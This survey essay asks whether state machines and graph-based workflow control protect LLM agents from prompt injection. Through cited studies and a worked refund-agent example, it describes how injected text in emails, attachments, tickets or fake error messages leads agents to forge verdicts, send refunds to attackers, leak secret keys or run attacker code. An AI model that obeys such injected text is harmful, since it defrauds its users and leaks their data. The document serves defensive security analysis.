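# Whether structured workflow control protects LLM agents against prompt injection

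## What workflow control is and what prompt injection does

A large language model on its own produces text. An agent is a program in which the model reads inputs and chooses actions or fills in their details, and ordinary software carries them out. An action is usually a tool call, a request to run an outside function, such as sending an email or moving money, with given arguments. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop that a typical agent runs. The program gives the model the developer's standing instructions and the user's request, sometimes with documents from a database. The model may reason in writing about what to do, and then generates the name of a tool and its arguments. Software runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input, and the loop starts again.

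In that loop the model decides at every turn what happens next, and people check its work only occasionally. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) includes in its definition that human oversight is much less frequent than action. Many developers want tighter control. Anthropic distinguishes workflows, in which predefined code paths direct models and tools, from agents in a narrow sense, in which the model directs its own process. Both are agents in the wider sense, and they differ only by degree, since a developer can let the model choose every step, choose between two, or choose none.

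Workflow control means that code outside the model fixes or limits the order of steps. People often use it for reliability, since models lose track of long tasks. It also seems useful for security, because an attacker who fools the model should not be able to choose the next step if code chooses it. How much protection this gives depends on what the attacker can reach and which model outputs the workflow still uses.

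### Prompt injection

Untrusted content is text or images the agent reads that may come from someone other than its user or developer, such as web pages, incoming mail, shared files and tool results. Prompt injection is an attack in which such content makes the model do what the attacker wants instead of its assigned task. Security researchers also use the term for direct injection, where the attacker types into the chat to try to override the developer's instructions. The indirect form, where the attacker plants text in something the agent will fetch, is the harder problem for agents with tools because the victim is the user.

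*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced indirect injection and demonstrated it on systems including Microsoft's Bing Chat. Invisible text on a web page could steer the chat sidebar reading that page. An attacker can also send the text by email, plant it in a code repository or trick a user into pasting it. None of these methods requires access to the victim's computer. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) points out that an attack succeeds only when the model follows the injected instruction, not as soon as the instruction appears in the input.

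A model can follow an injected instruction because software converts the developer's instructions, the user's request and the fetched web page into tokens (words and word fragments), joins them into one sequence and passes it through the same network. Developers put markers around the untrusted part. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) rates such markers as useful engineering practice but not as a hard boundary. The markers are tokens too, and nothing in the network forces the model to treat the text inside them as untrusted.

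*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) compares prompt injection with SQL injection, in which attackers typed database commands into web forms. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection by fixing the structure of the command before any user input enters, so the database cannot parse the input as a command. This works because SQL has a grammar that separates commands from data. Natural language has no such grammar, and developers train models to follow instructions wherever they appear.

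Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, measured the problem with harmless text. Their test gives a model a task, such as judging the sentiment of a passage, and inserts an unrelated question into the passage, such as what a group of crows is called. If the word "murder" appears in the output, the model has answered the question instead of analysing it as part of the passage. The separation score is based on the cases in which the model's output contains the expected word when the question is placed among the instructions. It is the share of those cases in which the word does not appear when the question is placed in the data instead. On their dataset of 9,160 test cases, no model reached high separation, and better prompts or further training either helped little or made the model less useful. The scores are for 2024 models, but *Are You Reading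 the Right Thing?*, published two years later, still describes models as receiving instructions and data in a single token sequence.

Can better training ever close the gap? Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, argue that it cannot do so completely. Suppose a detector looks at one internal representation and guesses whether it came from trusted or untrusted text. With even odds beforehand, the lowest error rate that any detector can reach is

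½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if trusted and untrusted text produce the same spread of representations and 1 if the two never overlap. For single tokens the overlap is plain, since the word "write" has the same vector in an instruction and in an email. For the deeper layers, which take context into account, the preprint assumes an overlap and does not prove one, and a sceptic could reasonably press on that point. The result also concerns perfect prevention only and leaves open how rare failures might become.

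The theorem covers decisions that the network itself computes. It excludes external policy engines, which are programs outside the model that decide whether a tool call may go ahead. A workflow therefore falls outside the theorem only to the extent that its code makes the decisions instead of carrying out choices the model has made.

### State machines and the software that runs them

The tidiest form of workflow control is a state machine, a set of states with permitted transitions between them, each transition subject to a condition called a guard. Written out, it consists of:

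- a finite set S of states, with a start state s₀ and a set F of final states;
- a set T of transitions (s, g, s′), each meaning that the run may move from s to s′ if the guard g is true;
- a history h of everything the run has produced so far, on which the guards operate.

At each step, the software does the work attached to the current state, adds the result to h, evaluates the guards on the outgoing transitions and follows one whose guard is true. If T contains no transition from s to s′, the software is guaranteed not to make that move, whatever h contains or the model writes.

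*StateFlow* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to language models. It combines the guards into one function, δ: S × H → S, which takes the current state and the history and returns the next state. Each state has a list of actions to perform on entry, which can add a fixed prompt, call the model or run a tool. The run ends at a final state or after a maximum number of transitions. One *StateFlow* machine answers questions about a database using the states Init, Observe, Solve, Verify, Error and End. Init always lists the tables. A failed command leads to Error, and a successful query leads to Verify, where the model judges whether the result answers the question.

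With OpenAI's GPT-3.5, this machine solved 63.7% of 1,034 database questions. ReAct, a prompting method that leaves the order of steps to the model, solved 50.7% at nearly five times the cost. So the structure helped, at least with the models of the time, but nobody was trying to mislead the model in this test.

Wu and colleagues allow two ways of computing δ, and the choice between them matters a good deal for security. Code can search the last output for a fixed string such as "Error", or another model call can decide whether the condition holds. Both appear as the same arrow on a diagram of the workflow.

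The orchestrator is the software that runs a workflow, calls the model at each step and passes results on. LangGraph, a library documented in LangChain's *Graph API*, builds workflows from a shared state, nodes and edges. The state is a set of named slots that hold data. Nodes are functions that read the state and return updates to it, and edges determine which node runs next. A fixed edge always leads to the same node, while a conditional edge calls a routing function that receives the current state and returns the name of the next node.

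Suppose a user asks an assistant to pay a bill saved as a text file, and a developer has built a graph for such requests. The orchestrator starts with a Read node, which loads the file into the shared state. A fixed edge leads to Extract, where the model writes the payee's account number and the amount into the state. Another fixed edge leads to Check, where the model compares the bill with past payments and writes a verdict, "normal" or "suspicious". Next is a conditional edge, whose routing function returns Pay if the verdict is "normal" and otherwise Ask, which asks the user what to do. Pay sends the bank a payment request with whatever account number and amount the state holds, and the run ends.

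Real graphs can be looser than this. In LangGraph, a node or even a tool can return a command that both updates the state and specifies the next node, so an auditor who reads only the declared edges can miss a route.

### Where the model's output enters

Code fixes the order of the nodes in the bill workflow, but the model's output still enters the workflow in three places. The model writes the text that a step produces, which later steps read and the user may see at the end. It also influences which step runs next, because the routing code acts on a verdict the model wrote. Finally, it supplies the arguments of the tool call, which here are the account number and the amount.

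The model reads the bill before it writes any of these, so whoever wrote the bill has some influence over all of them. Making the routing function deterministic does not help, because it will still pass on a verdict that the attacker caused.

### The attacker, and what there is to protect

In the threat model that Narisetty and colleagues describe as standard, the attacker writes the content of at least one untrusted source, may know the whole design, including its defences, and can revise the attack to get around them. The attacker cannot alter the workflow's code, the model's weights or the user's request. Trusting the user's request is a known weakness, because a user who pastes in text from a stranger's web page may include an attack in the request.

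*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, NVIDIA, several universities and elsewhere, treats the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats a program it runs. The security argument therefore depends on a small set of trusted parts rather than on the model resisting manipulation. These are mainly the policy and the reference monitor, a component outside the model that checks every action against the policy before the action takes effect. In a workflow, the orchestrator and its guards are also trusted parts.

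This suggests testing any workflow by assuming that the attacker dictates everything the model writes after it first reads untrusted content, and then working out what can still go wrong. In the bill workflow, the attacker cannot send an email, because no node sends one, and cannot trigger two payments, because the graph passes through Pay once. However, the attacker can set the verdict to "normal" and the account number to their own.

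Three properties help sort such outcomes. Control-flow integrity means that untrusted content cannot add, remove or reorder the actions a workflow permits. An agent without a graph violates this property if it pays the bill and then follows a line in the file to make a second transfer, this one to the attacker.

Data-flow integrity means that untrusted content cannot set the arguments of sensitive actions or the values that choose a branch, unless a policy allows it. The bill workflow violates this if it makes exactly one payment, at the right time, but to the wrong account. The policy exception is needed because the account number on an honest bill also comes from the bill. Someone has to decide which sources may fill that field, for instance by letting the assistant pay only accounts the user has paid before. A forged verdict also counts as a breach of data flow here, because it lets the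 attacker choose the route, even though the graph permits that route.

Confidentiality means that private data reaches only the recipients that the policy permits. The payment can have the correct amount and payee and still break confidentiality if its reference line shows the payee the user's recent transactions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a real leak in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. A hidden instruction in a code file led the agent to read secret keys and then run a harmless-looking network test command, which leaked the keys in the address it looked up. Claude Code asked for human approval before many commands that could send data out, but not before that one.

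Other authors draw the lines a little differently. Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, require that every action trace back to an instruction from an authenticated user, which comes close to control-flow integrity, and they use "data flow integrity" largely for keeping sensitive data away from the wrong destinations. They also name a property that the three above leave out. Let J(q, d) be the agent's decision on request q after reading data d, and let δ be added text that has no bearing on the right answer. Judgment integrity requires

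J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d)

so that the addition changes nothing. Their example is an agent that reviews scientific papers and gives a better mark to a paper that praises itself. Every tool call in that run is legitimate, and a monitor that checks only actions has nothing to object to.

### Correctness and robustness

Workflow correctness means doing the specified steps properly on the inputs that ordinary use brings. Let D be the distribution of those inputs, W(x) a run of the workflow on input x, and ε a failure rate that the developer will tolerate:

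Pr [ W(x) meets its specification ] ≥ 1 − ε, for x drawn from D

Adversarial robustness means keeping to a security policy on every input an attacker can choose. Let q be the user's request and A the set of everything the attacker could write:

for every q and every a in A: W(q, a) keeps to the policy

Testers can estimate the correctness figure by sampling. The robustness formula contains no distribution to sample from. Because models pick their words partly at random, the formula has to hold for every output the model might give.

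A high score on correctness does not imply robustness, for two reasons. The first is that the score is an average, so rare inputs barely affect it. Some peculiar wording of a bill might turn up in ordinary use once in a billion times. A workflow that always fails on that wording would lose only a billionth of its score, but an attacker would send only bills with that wording.

The other reason is that an attacker can easily send many emails. If an attack works 1% of the time and tries are independent, the probability of at least one success in n tries is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 10% for 10 tries and 63% for 100. Real tries are not fully independent. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5, now an older model, where the success rate rises from 4.7% at one attempt to 63.0% at a hundred. Independence would predict about 99%. A transition that does not exist in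 the graph has zero probability, however many times the attacker tries. This is the main attraction of moving decisions from the model into code.

### The AgentDojo benchmark

Most measured claims about defences in this field rest on one test suite, *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). It simulates four environments: an office workspace with email, calendar and files; the team chat Slack; a travel agency; and a bank. Each has working tools, dummy data and user tasks, such as paying a bill from a text file in the banking environment. The suite has 97 user tasks in all and 27 injection tasks, which are attackers' goals, such as sending as much money as possible to the attacker's account. It places the attack text where a stranger's text would normally appear, in an email body or a web page that the agent has to read for its task.

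Pairing each user task with each injection task in the same environment gives 629 security cases (40 × 6 for the workspace, 21 × 5 for Slack, 20 × 7 for travel and 16 × 9 for the bank). The suite has grown since, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) counts over 900 pairs, so totals differ between papers.

AgentDojo reports three metrics. Benign utility is the share of user tasks the agent solves when there is no attack. Utility under attack is the share of security cases in which the agent solves the user's task without harmful side effects. The targeted attack success rate is the share of cases in which the attacker achieves their goal. Fixed code computes all three from the state of the environment, for instance by checking whether money was transferred. Debenedetti and colleagues did not use a language model as the judge because a good injection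 might also fool the judge.

An attack counts as successful only if the agent carries out every part of it, so the success rate can make a defence look stronger than it is. One travel injection asks the agent to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and email out the user's personal information. OpenAI's GPT-4o never did both, but it often did one, which counts as a failed attack.

The original paper includes a small experiment in workflow control, a "tool filter" defence in which the model lists the tools it needs before it reads any untrusted content, and the software withholds the rest. The attack success rate against GPT-4o fell to 7.5%, mostly because many user tasks only read data, while the attacks have to write or send something. In 17% of the cases, the tools needed for the task were also enough for the attack. For example, paying a bill requires the same transfer tool that an attacker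 would use to steal money. Debenedetti and colleagues thought such cases might call for stricter isolation, such as a dual LLM design, in which one model plans without seeing untrusted content and another, without tools, reads it. Even then, they noted, text in a hotel listing could still lead the reading model to recommend that hotel.

A defence that blocks all 629 of AgentDojo's attacks may still be vulnerable. Even if those attacks were a random sample of all attacks, the result would be compatible with a true success rate of nearly 0.5%, and at that rate at least one of a hundred independent tries would succeed about 39% of the time. Nor are they a random sample, since they predate the defence under test, whereas a real attacker adapts to it. Debenedetti and colleagues meant AgentDojo as a framework to which others would add adaptive attacks.

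Wang and colleagues raise a different objection that applies directly to fixed workflows. In existing benchmarks such as AgentDojo, the user's request mostly specifies the whole task, so a defence can ignore whatever the agent reads along the way with little loss of usefulness. Real tasks often depend on what the agent finds, such as a configuration file to follow or a condition to check first. AgentDyn, a newer benchmark that *StepGuard* (2026) uses alongside AgentDojo, includes tasks where the plan must change midway and third-party instructions that the agent should follow. A workflow that fixes every step in advance may look safe and useful on AgentDojo but be unable to do such tasks.

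## A refund agent built as a state machine

Suppose an online shop uses a language model to handle emails from customers who want refunds. The developer does not want the model to decide when to send money, so the agent runs as a state machine with five states: Intake, Verify, Decide, Refund and Close. The shop is the agent's user, and everything in a customer's email is untrusted content.

The agent has four tools, and the orchestrator runs each of them in one state only:

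- In Intake, the model reads the email and writes down the order number, and `find_order` fetches that order from the shop's database.
- In Verify, `open_attachment` loads the receipt or photograph that came with the email. The model compares it with the order and writes "verified" or "unverified".
- In Decide, no tool runs. The model reads the shop's refund rules and writes "refund" or "refuse", along with an amount and a bank account.
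- In Refund, `send_refund` pays that amount to that account.
- In Close, `send_reply` sends the customer a message that the model has written, and the run ends.

| From | To | Guard | What the guard reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | Verify | an order with this number exists | the shop's database |
| Intake | Close | no order with this number exists | the shop's database |
| Verify | Decide | the verdict is "verified" | the model's output |
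| Verify | Close | the verdict is "unverified" | the model's output |
| Decide | Refund | the decision is "refund" | the model's output |
| Decide | Close | the decision is "refuse" | the model's output |
| Refund | Close | always true | nothing |

Four of the seven guards read only what the model wrote. The two that read the database look up an order number that the model copied from the email, so a thief can get past Intake with any real order number, including a stranger's.

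### What the machine rules out and what it leaves

An agent that chooses its own steps might read an email claiming that a manager has already approved the refund, and call `send_refund` immediately. The state machine cannot do this, because the table has no transition from Intake to Refund. It also cannot pay twice in one run or pay after Close. These guarantees hold whatever the model writes, provided the orchestrator has no bugs. But they apply only within a single run, so a thief who sends five emails starts five runs, each of which can make a payment.

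Assume, as before, that the attacker dictates everything the model writes after it reads the email. The attacker gives a real order number and attaches a document containing text aimed at the model. The model writes "verified", then "refund", then $5,000 and the attacker's account number. The machine passes through Intake, Verify, Decide, Refund and Close in the correct order, every guard is true, and the log looks like that of an ordinary refund. If the order belongs to another customer, the model also has that customer's details in its context and can include them in its reply to the attacker.

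False verdicts like this are realistic. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) describes 3,000 trials in which models wrote industrial compliance records from documents containing injected text. The attacks succeeded in 65.1% of all trials and in 70.4% of those on quality-control inspection, which is probably the task most like Verify. Attacks that aimed to falsify a result succeeded most often, in 74% to 97% of trials depending on the task. If Verify and Decide each failed 74% of the time, independently, a thief would get past both in about 55% of attempts. The rate would probably be higher in practice, because the same email influences both answers.

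Putting the payment call in code might make the attack easier. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) reports tests of seven browser agents against attacks that the testers revised up to 64 times per task. Against Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, attacks that only had to change the agent's answer succeeded 40.57% of the time, compared with 7.90% for attacks that had to change something in an application. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5 the figures were 81.43% and 28.52%. In the refund machine, the attacker only has to get a wrong answer from the model, and the code then sends the money. The gap may not carry over from browser agents to workflows, but it is a reason not to treat a model's verdict as a strong guard.

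### Counting the permitted sequences

Four tools in sequences of one to five calls give

4 + 4² + 4³ + 4⁴ + 4⁵ = 1,364

possible orders. The refund machine permits three of them:

- `find_order`, `send_reply`
- `find_order`, `open_attachment`, `send_reply`
- `find_order`, `open_attachment`, `send_refund`, `send_reply`

The state machine therefore rules out 99.8% of the 1,364 sequences. Of those 1,364, 1,001 contain at least one refund, compared with one of the three the machine allows. This reduction would matter if attackers picked sequences at random, but a thief would choose the one that contains a refund.

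Let P be the set of tool sequences that the attacker can bring about, and let A(p) be the set of arguments that the attacker can cause on sequence p. The most the shop can lose in one run is

max loss(p, a), over every p in P and every a in A(p)

Removing sequences from P lowers this maximum only if it removes every sequence that reaches it. With no limit on the amount, a single call to `send_refund` can empty the shop's account, so the worst loss is the same with three permitted sequences as with 1,364. If the bank refused any payment above $100, an agent free to make five calls could lose $500 in a run, while the state machine could lose only $100. That is a real gain, but a thief could still take $500 by sending five emails.

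The machine confines the attacker to its permitted paths. It is secure only if

for every p in P and every a in A(p): the policy accepts (p, a)

Whether the policy should accept a run depends on facts outside the graph. The same sequence that correctly refunds $40 to a customer who returned a lamp would let a customer who kept the lamp steal $40. Paying refunds is the agent's purpose, so the developer cannot delete the path and must make it depend on something that a dishonest customer does not control.

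### Moving the guards into code

In a repaired version, customers sign in before they write. Let u be the account that the customer has signed in to and o the order that the model has picked out. The orchestrator moves from Decide to Refund only if

owner(o) = u, and returned(o), and days since delivery(o) ≤ 30, and refunded(o) = 0

All four facts come from the shop's own records. The value of returned(o), for example, comes from the warehouse, where staff scan parcels as they arrive. The model no longer supplies an amount or an account number. Code sets the amount to what the customer paid for the order and refunds it to the card used for the purchase. It also marks the order as refunded in the same database transaction that authorises the payment, so two emails arriving together cannot both trigger a refund. The model's verdict can still be used to stop a refund and refer it to a member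 of staff, but it can no longer cause a payment on its own.

The repaired machine still permits the same three tool sequences, but it restricts when the harmful sequence can run and which arguments it can take. An attacker with full control of the model can now trigger only refunds that the shop owes, and only to the card that paid for the order. The attacker can still make the agent refuse a valid claim or write a misleading reply, but that reply cannot contain another customer's address if `find_order` returns only orders that belong to account u.

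The repair works only if an attacker can't influence the records. If a second model fills in the "returned" field after reading customers' emails, the guard still depends on text the attacker wrote. Some claims also have no record to check. A customer who says that a mug arrived broken can send a photograph, but no database shows whether the mug is broken. The shop can have a person review each of these claims, or it can let the model decide and limit the damage, say to one claim of at most $20 per account each year. A thief with fifty accounts could then take up to $1,000 a year, a loss the shop can calculate in advance when deciding whether to accept it.

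*Blueprint First, Model Second* (Qiu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a guard of this kind in a workflow at Alibaba that diagnoses servers running out of memory. One step copies the server's memory to a file, which briefly freezes the program and slows the service if customers are using that server. The engine blocks this step until the server has left the pool that receives traffic. Before the developers added this check, about six incidents a quarter involved a copy taken from a live server, and afterwards there were none. These incidents were ordinary mistakes, not attacks, but the guard would work equally well against an attacker because it does not depend on anything the model writes.

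Code outside the model can still have rules that are too loose. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) compares several defences in a partly simulated test. With only a warning in the prompt, the most effective kind of attack succeeded within ten attempts 99.5% of the time. With one of the monitors outside the model, the figure was 7.7%. It stayed the same when the experimenters replaced their assumed rates of obeying injected text with rates measured on a small open model, so the monitor's protection did not depend on how well that model resisted. But the monitor's rules still let some attacks through, and the figure rose to 23.1% when the experimenters assumed a fully compromised model.

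### What the builders claimed

A model in a workflow system can still influence the path if the guards depend on its output, although developers often say that it no longer controls the path. *LLM-as-Code* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that looping, branching and sequencing belong in ordinary code, and that a model called from such code "cannot alter the program's execution path". It also describes a function that prompts the model with "which stage next?" and branches on the answer. The code limits the model to the listed stages, but the model still chooses among them. The paper also notes that forcing a model's output into a fixed format guarantees the form of a decision but not its correctness. In the refund agent, for example, "verified" is a valid value whether or not it is true.

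*Graph-Based Agentic AI with LangGraph* (Pearson, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026), a practitioners' guide to the library introduced earlier, gives working code for three workflows: database queries with a repair loop, answering questions from retrieved documents, and reviewing requests against company policy. In the policy workflow, a routing function reads a field called `risk_level` and pauses for a human reviewer when the value is "high". Pearson and colleagues advise that the model may draft content, but the application's state should determine whether to escalate. This is good advice as long as the model has not written the relevant part of the state. If a model scores the risk after reading an attacker's text, the attacker can avoid the reviewer by getting the model to score it "low".

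Qiu and colleagues limit the model's role more strictly. An expert writes the procedure as a program, which they call a blueprint, and the model handles limited tasks inside it, such as interpreting a log. In their memory-diagnosis workflow, the model explains the likely cause and suggests a remedy, and a person reviews the draft before anyone acts on it. Someone who planted text in a log could still mislead the reviewer, but could not change which steps the workflow follows.

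### What they measured

Most of the published tests measure reliability, and they support enforcing steps in code. To check whether workflows help only because they include guidance on how to do the task, several of the builders gave the same guidance to an ordinary agent as text.

Wu and colleagues rewrote the prompt of their baseline, ReAct, to follow the same procedure as their state machine for database questions. With GPT-3.5, this closed about half the gap between ReAct and the state machine. With GPT-4, the rewritten prompt scored slightly lower than the original (57.9% against 60.2%), while the state machine scored 69.3%. These results are from 2024, and both models are now old.

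Qiu and colleagues tested their blueprint agent on TravelPlanner, a benchmark in which an agent must plan a trip that meets budget and route requirements and many smaller rules. With Claude Sonnet 4, the blueprint agent produced a fully valid plan for 35.56% of requests, compared with 18.00% for ATLAS, a multi-agent system from Google. The researchers then added all the blueprint's rules to the baselines' prompts and ran 100 of the tasks. On a scale of rule satisfaction, the blueprint agent scored 37.2 and ATLAS, still the best baseline, scored 24.5.

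Some of these numbers are inconsistent. The paper reports only 11 violations of commonsense rules over 1,000 tasks, but also that 54.44% of plans satisfied all such rules, which would leave about 456 plans with at least one violation. The scores in the 100-task comparison are also far lower than the main results imply under the paper's definition of the score. So the size of the gain is doubtful, even if its direction agrees with the other studies.

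The blueprint agent committed more violations than ATLAS (336 against 265) of the limits that travellers stated outright, such as a budget. Qiu and colleagues explain that they had concentrated on the unstated rules and had not written checks for the stated ones. This matters for security because a workflow that never breaks the rules written into its code may still break others.

*POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) tested customer-service agents, so its system is the closest to the refund example. PolicyGuide turns a company's written policy into a graph. Before the agent answers each message, a separate verifier model determines how far each request has progressed through the graph and tells the agent which step is missing. The tests used GPT-5.4 with simulated airline, retail and telecom customers, and counted a task as solved only if the agent succeeded in all four trials. Averaged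 over the three settings, the share of solved tasks rose from 42% with ReAct to 62% with PolicyGuide. About 70% of that gain came from telecom (19% to 61%), where the policy prescribes long sequences of diagnosis and repair, and most of the rest came from airline (46% to 62%). The change in retail was not statistically significant.

Kang and colleagues also tried giving the agent the graph as text in its prompt, without a verifier to enforce it. On telecom tasks that required a change to the customer's account, this agent solved 5.3%, the same share as ReAct, while the full system solved 68.4%.

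Qi and colleagues report the largest headline figure, for an agent that operates a computer through its screen. Using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and at most 15 steps per task, the agent completed 86.8% of tasks in the three parts of the OSWorld benchmark that they targeted. The same model without their program scored 72.1% with up to 100 steps. However, they took this baseline from a public leaderboard instead of rerunning it, so differences in set-up may explain some of the gap.

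None of these reliability tests included an attacker. Wu, Qiu and Qi and their colleagues used benchmarks made up of honest tasks, and Pearson and colleagues describe their work as a design guide and report no benchmark. These workflow correctness results indicate that a model inside a program skips fewer steps, but they don't show what happens when somebody tries to make it reach a false verdict.

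### What a search for workflow bugs finds

Developers can also check a workflow without running it. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows*, collected 861 problem reports from 13 software frameworks for building agents, including LangGraph. They classed 783 as workflow bugs, meaning faults in how the developer had connected the steps. The bugs fall into six groups:

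- workflows that stall or never stop
- steps that pass on data of the wrong type
- routes to steps that do not exist or lead nowhere
- shared state that one step overwrites or reads at the wrong time
- nested workflows with missing inputs
- steps with tools they should not have, or human approvals in the wrong place

In one incident, two agents kept passing work back and forth with no exit condition and ran up a bill of $47,000.

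Their analyser, APSIS, converts a workflow into a graph annotated with what each step does, and compares it with patterns for known bugs. On 135 faulty workflows and their corrected versions, it found 84% of the faults, and 91% of its warnings were right. The frameworks' own checks caught none of the 135. APSIS also found 36 previously unknown bugs in open-source projects, and the maintainers have fixed 33 of them.

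An attacker could exploit some of these bugs. In one project, the workflow returned its final revision without sending it to the reviewer. In another, separate customers of the same service shared a memory store. The designer of a state machine needs to know that the permitted paths match the diagram.

The refund machine has a different kind of weakness. Chen and colleagues distinguish prompt injection from workflow bugs, and where a router can send a run to several valid steps, APSIS assumes it may choose any of them. It checks that each choice leads somewhere sensible, but not who influences the choice. The original refund machine would probably pass, because every state is reachable, every route leads to a real state, and every run ends at Close. A forged "verified" sends the run along a transition the developer deliberately included. To catch the flaw, an analyser would have to treat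 the email as untrusted, follow it through the model into the verdict, the amount and the account number, and warn that all of these affect a payment.

### Tests with an attacker

A limited search found no experiment that holds the model and tools fixed and measures attack success with and without a state machine. The two closest studies both change something else as well.

Kang and colleagues tested PolicyGuide on 20 airline tasks from CRAFT, a set of attacks in which a simulated customer makes false claims to get a change that the policy forbids. The attacker types directly to the agent rather than planting text in a document, but a dishonest customer is the threat that matters for a refund agent. With GPT-5.4 throughout, the attack succeeded in 20.0% of trials against ReAct and 8.7% against PolicyGuide. Kang and colleagues attribute the difference to the verifier's rule that facts about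 eligibility count only when a tool result confirms them. This is the same idea as the repair above, except that a model applies the rule.

There were four trials per task, so the percentages correspond to about 16 successful attacks in 80 against ReAct and 7 against PolicyGuide. PolicyGuard, an earlier system that checks each proposed change but keeps no workflow graph, allowed 12.5%, or 10 in 80. A checker with no workflow would therefore have stopped six of the nine attacks that PolicyGuide prevented relative to ReAct, and the remaining difference of three trials is too small to credit to the graph. Enforcement is also incomplete. The software blocks only the first unauthorised change after each customer message, so an agent that repeats the call succeeds.

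*Why Trust Your Agent?* (2026) compares a single healthcare agent with a guided workflow on five models. With the workflow, the success rate of attacks through poisoned reference documents fell from 31% to 10%, and that of attacks through text in data fields fell from 42% to 25%. Besides ordering the steps, the workflow built its prompts on the server and left out the fields that the user's device sends. Tampering with those fields worked against the single agent 59% of the time on average, and replacing the identifier of one hospital visit with another worked almost every time. The experimenters did not test these attacks on the workflow because the fields never reach its prompt. That protection comes from controlling where data enters, and a fixed order of steps would not have provided it. The repaired refund machine uses the same kind of control when it takes the payee from the shop's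 records.

A cleaner experiment would give one model the same four tools and run it as a free agent, inside the original refund machine, and inside the repaired one, with attacks adapted to each setup. If the argument here is right, the original machine would stop attacks that need an extra step or steps in a different order, but would do little against an attacker who only wants a fraudulent refund.

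## Graphs of several agents and the state they share

The refund agent used one model for every step. For larger jobs, developers often divide the work among several agents, each with its own instructions and tools. One might browse the web, another read files, and another run code. In a multi-agent graph, the nodes are agents and the edges are permitted handovers from one agent to the next.

A system with several agents needs a way to choose which one works next. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) describes the common arrangements. In a round robin, the agents take turns in an order the developer fixes at the start. With a central orchestrator, a model chooses the next agent based on what the agents have reported, whereas the refund agent's orchestrator was ordinary code. Some systems also give the orchestrator a ledger, which is a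 running list of tasks and progress. LangGraph's conditional edges are more restrictive, because the routing function chooses only among agents the developer has listed.

Triedman and colleagues also distinguish data, the content an agent produces (such as a summary of a web page), from metadata, which is operational information such as error messages and progress reports. Orchestrators rely on metadata to recover when a step fails, so an attacker who can forge an error message can influence which agent runs next without changing the main output.

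### How a false report leads down a valid edge

Suppose a software company handles customers' fault reports with three agents. Reader reads the customer's ticket. Operator can run repair commands on the company's servers. Writer answers the customer. They share these fields:

| Field | Who writes it | Who reads it |
|---|---|---|
| `ticket` | the customer | Reader |
| `summary` | Reader | Operator and Writer |
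| `status` | Reader | the routing function |
| `result` | Operator | Writer |
| `reply` | Writer | the customer |

After Reader finishes, a conditional edge leads to Operator if `status` is "needs repair" and otherwise to Writer. The developer has deliberately kept the ticket away from Operator, the only agent with dangerous tools.

An attacker sends a ticket whose text makes Reader set the status to "needs repair" and write a summary of a nonexistent fault. The routing function reads the status correctly and sends the run to Operator. The summary looks like an ordinary report from Reader, so Operator runs the commands it seems to call for. The graph permits the edge from Reader to Operator and the log shows nothing irregular, even though the attacker's text caused the run to take that edge.

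A developer can find such routes before running anything. Let U₀ be the set of fields that hold untrusted content, and repeat

Uₖ₊₁ = Uₖ ∪ {fields written by a model that reads any field in Uₖ}

until no new field enters the set. Here U₀ contains only `ticket`. The first round adds `summary` and `status`, and the next adds `result` and `reply`. In the worst case, where the attacker dictates whatever a model writes after reading the attacker's text, the attacker controls every field in the final set. That includes `status`, which decides the route, and `summary`, which shapes the commands.

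The company could fix this the way the shop fixed its refund agent. The routing function would check the company's own monitoring system and send the run to Operator only if a service is down, and Operator could restart only that service. An orchestrator that reads the whole message history is harder to fix, because once any agent has read untrusted content and reported back, the attacker may influence every later choice of agent.

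### Control-flow hijacking

Triedman and colleagues named this kind of attack control-flow hijacking and tested it on the open-source frameworks Microsoft AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT. In these tests, the user asks for something harmless, such as the contents of a file or web page. The agent that opens it finds a false error report, to the effect that the system must run some code before it can show the content. The orchestrator treats this as an ordinary error and passes the job to the agent that runs code. The code then gives the attacker remote control of the machine.

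To count successes, the experimenters changed the code-running agent so that, at the point where it would have run the attacker's code, it wrote a marker to a file and stopped. They tried three styles of error message and two wordings of the user's request, ten times each, giving 60 runs for each pairing of model and orchestrator. In the main test, a web page led the agents to a second, malicious file. The attack succeeded in these shares of runs:

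| System | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, orchestrator with ledger | 58% | 88% | 88% | 33% |
| AutoGen, orchestrator without ledger | 65% | 98% | 78% | 38% |
| AutoGen, round robin | 73% | 100% | 73% | 60% |
| Crew AI | 62% | 43% | not tested | not tested |
| MetaGPT | 90% | 88% | 14% | 2% |

The paper's headline range, 45% to 64%, consists of averages across models. Its averages for AutoGen are lower than its per-model figures imply. For the round robin, the paper reports an average of 58%, but the four per-model figures average about 77%. The per-model figures are therefore a better guide, though they depend heavily on the set-up. With GPT-4o, the attack on MetaGPT succeeded in 90% of runs when it came through a web page but in only 8% through a local file. All four models date from 2024, and newer ones may be less susceptible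 to false error messages.

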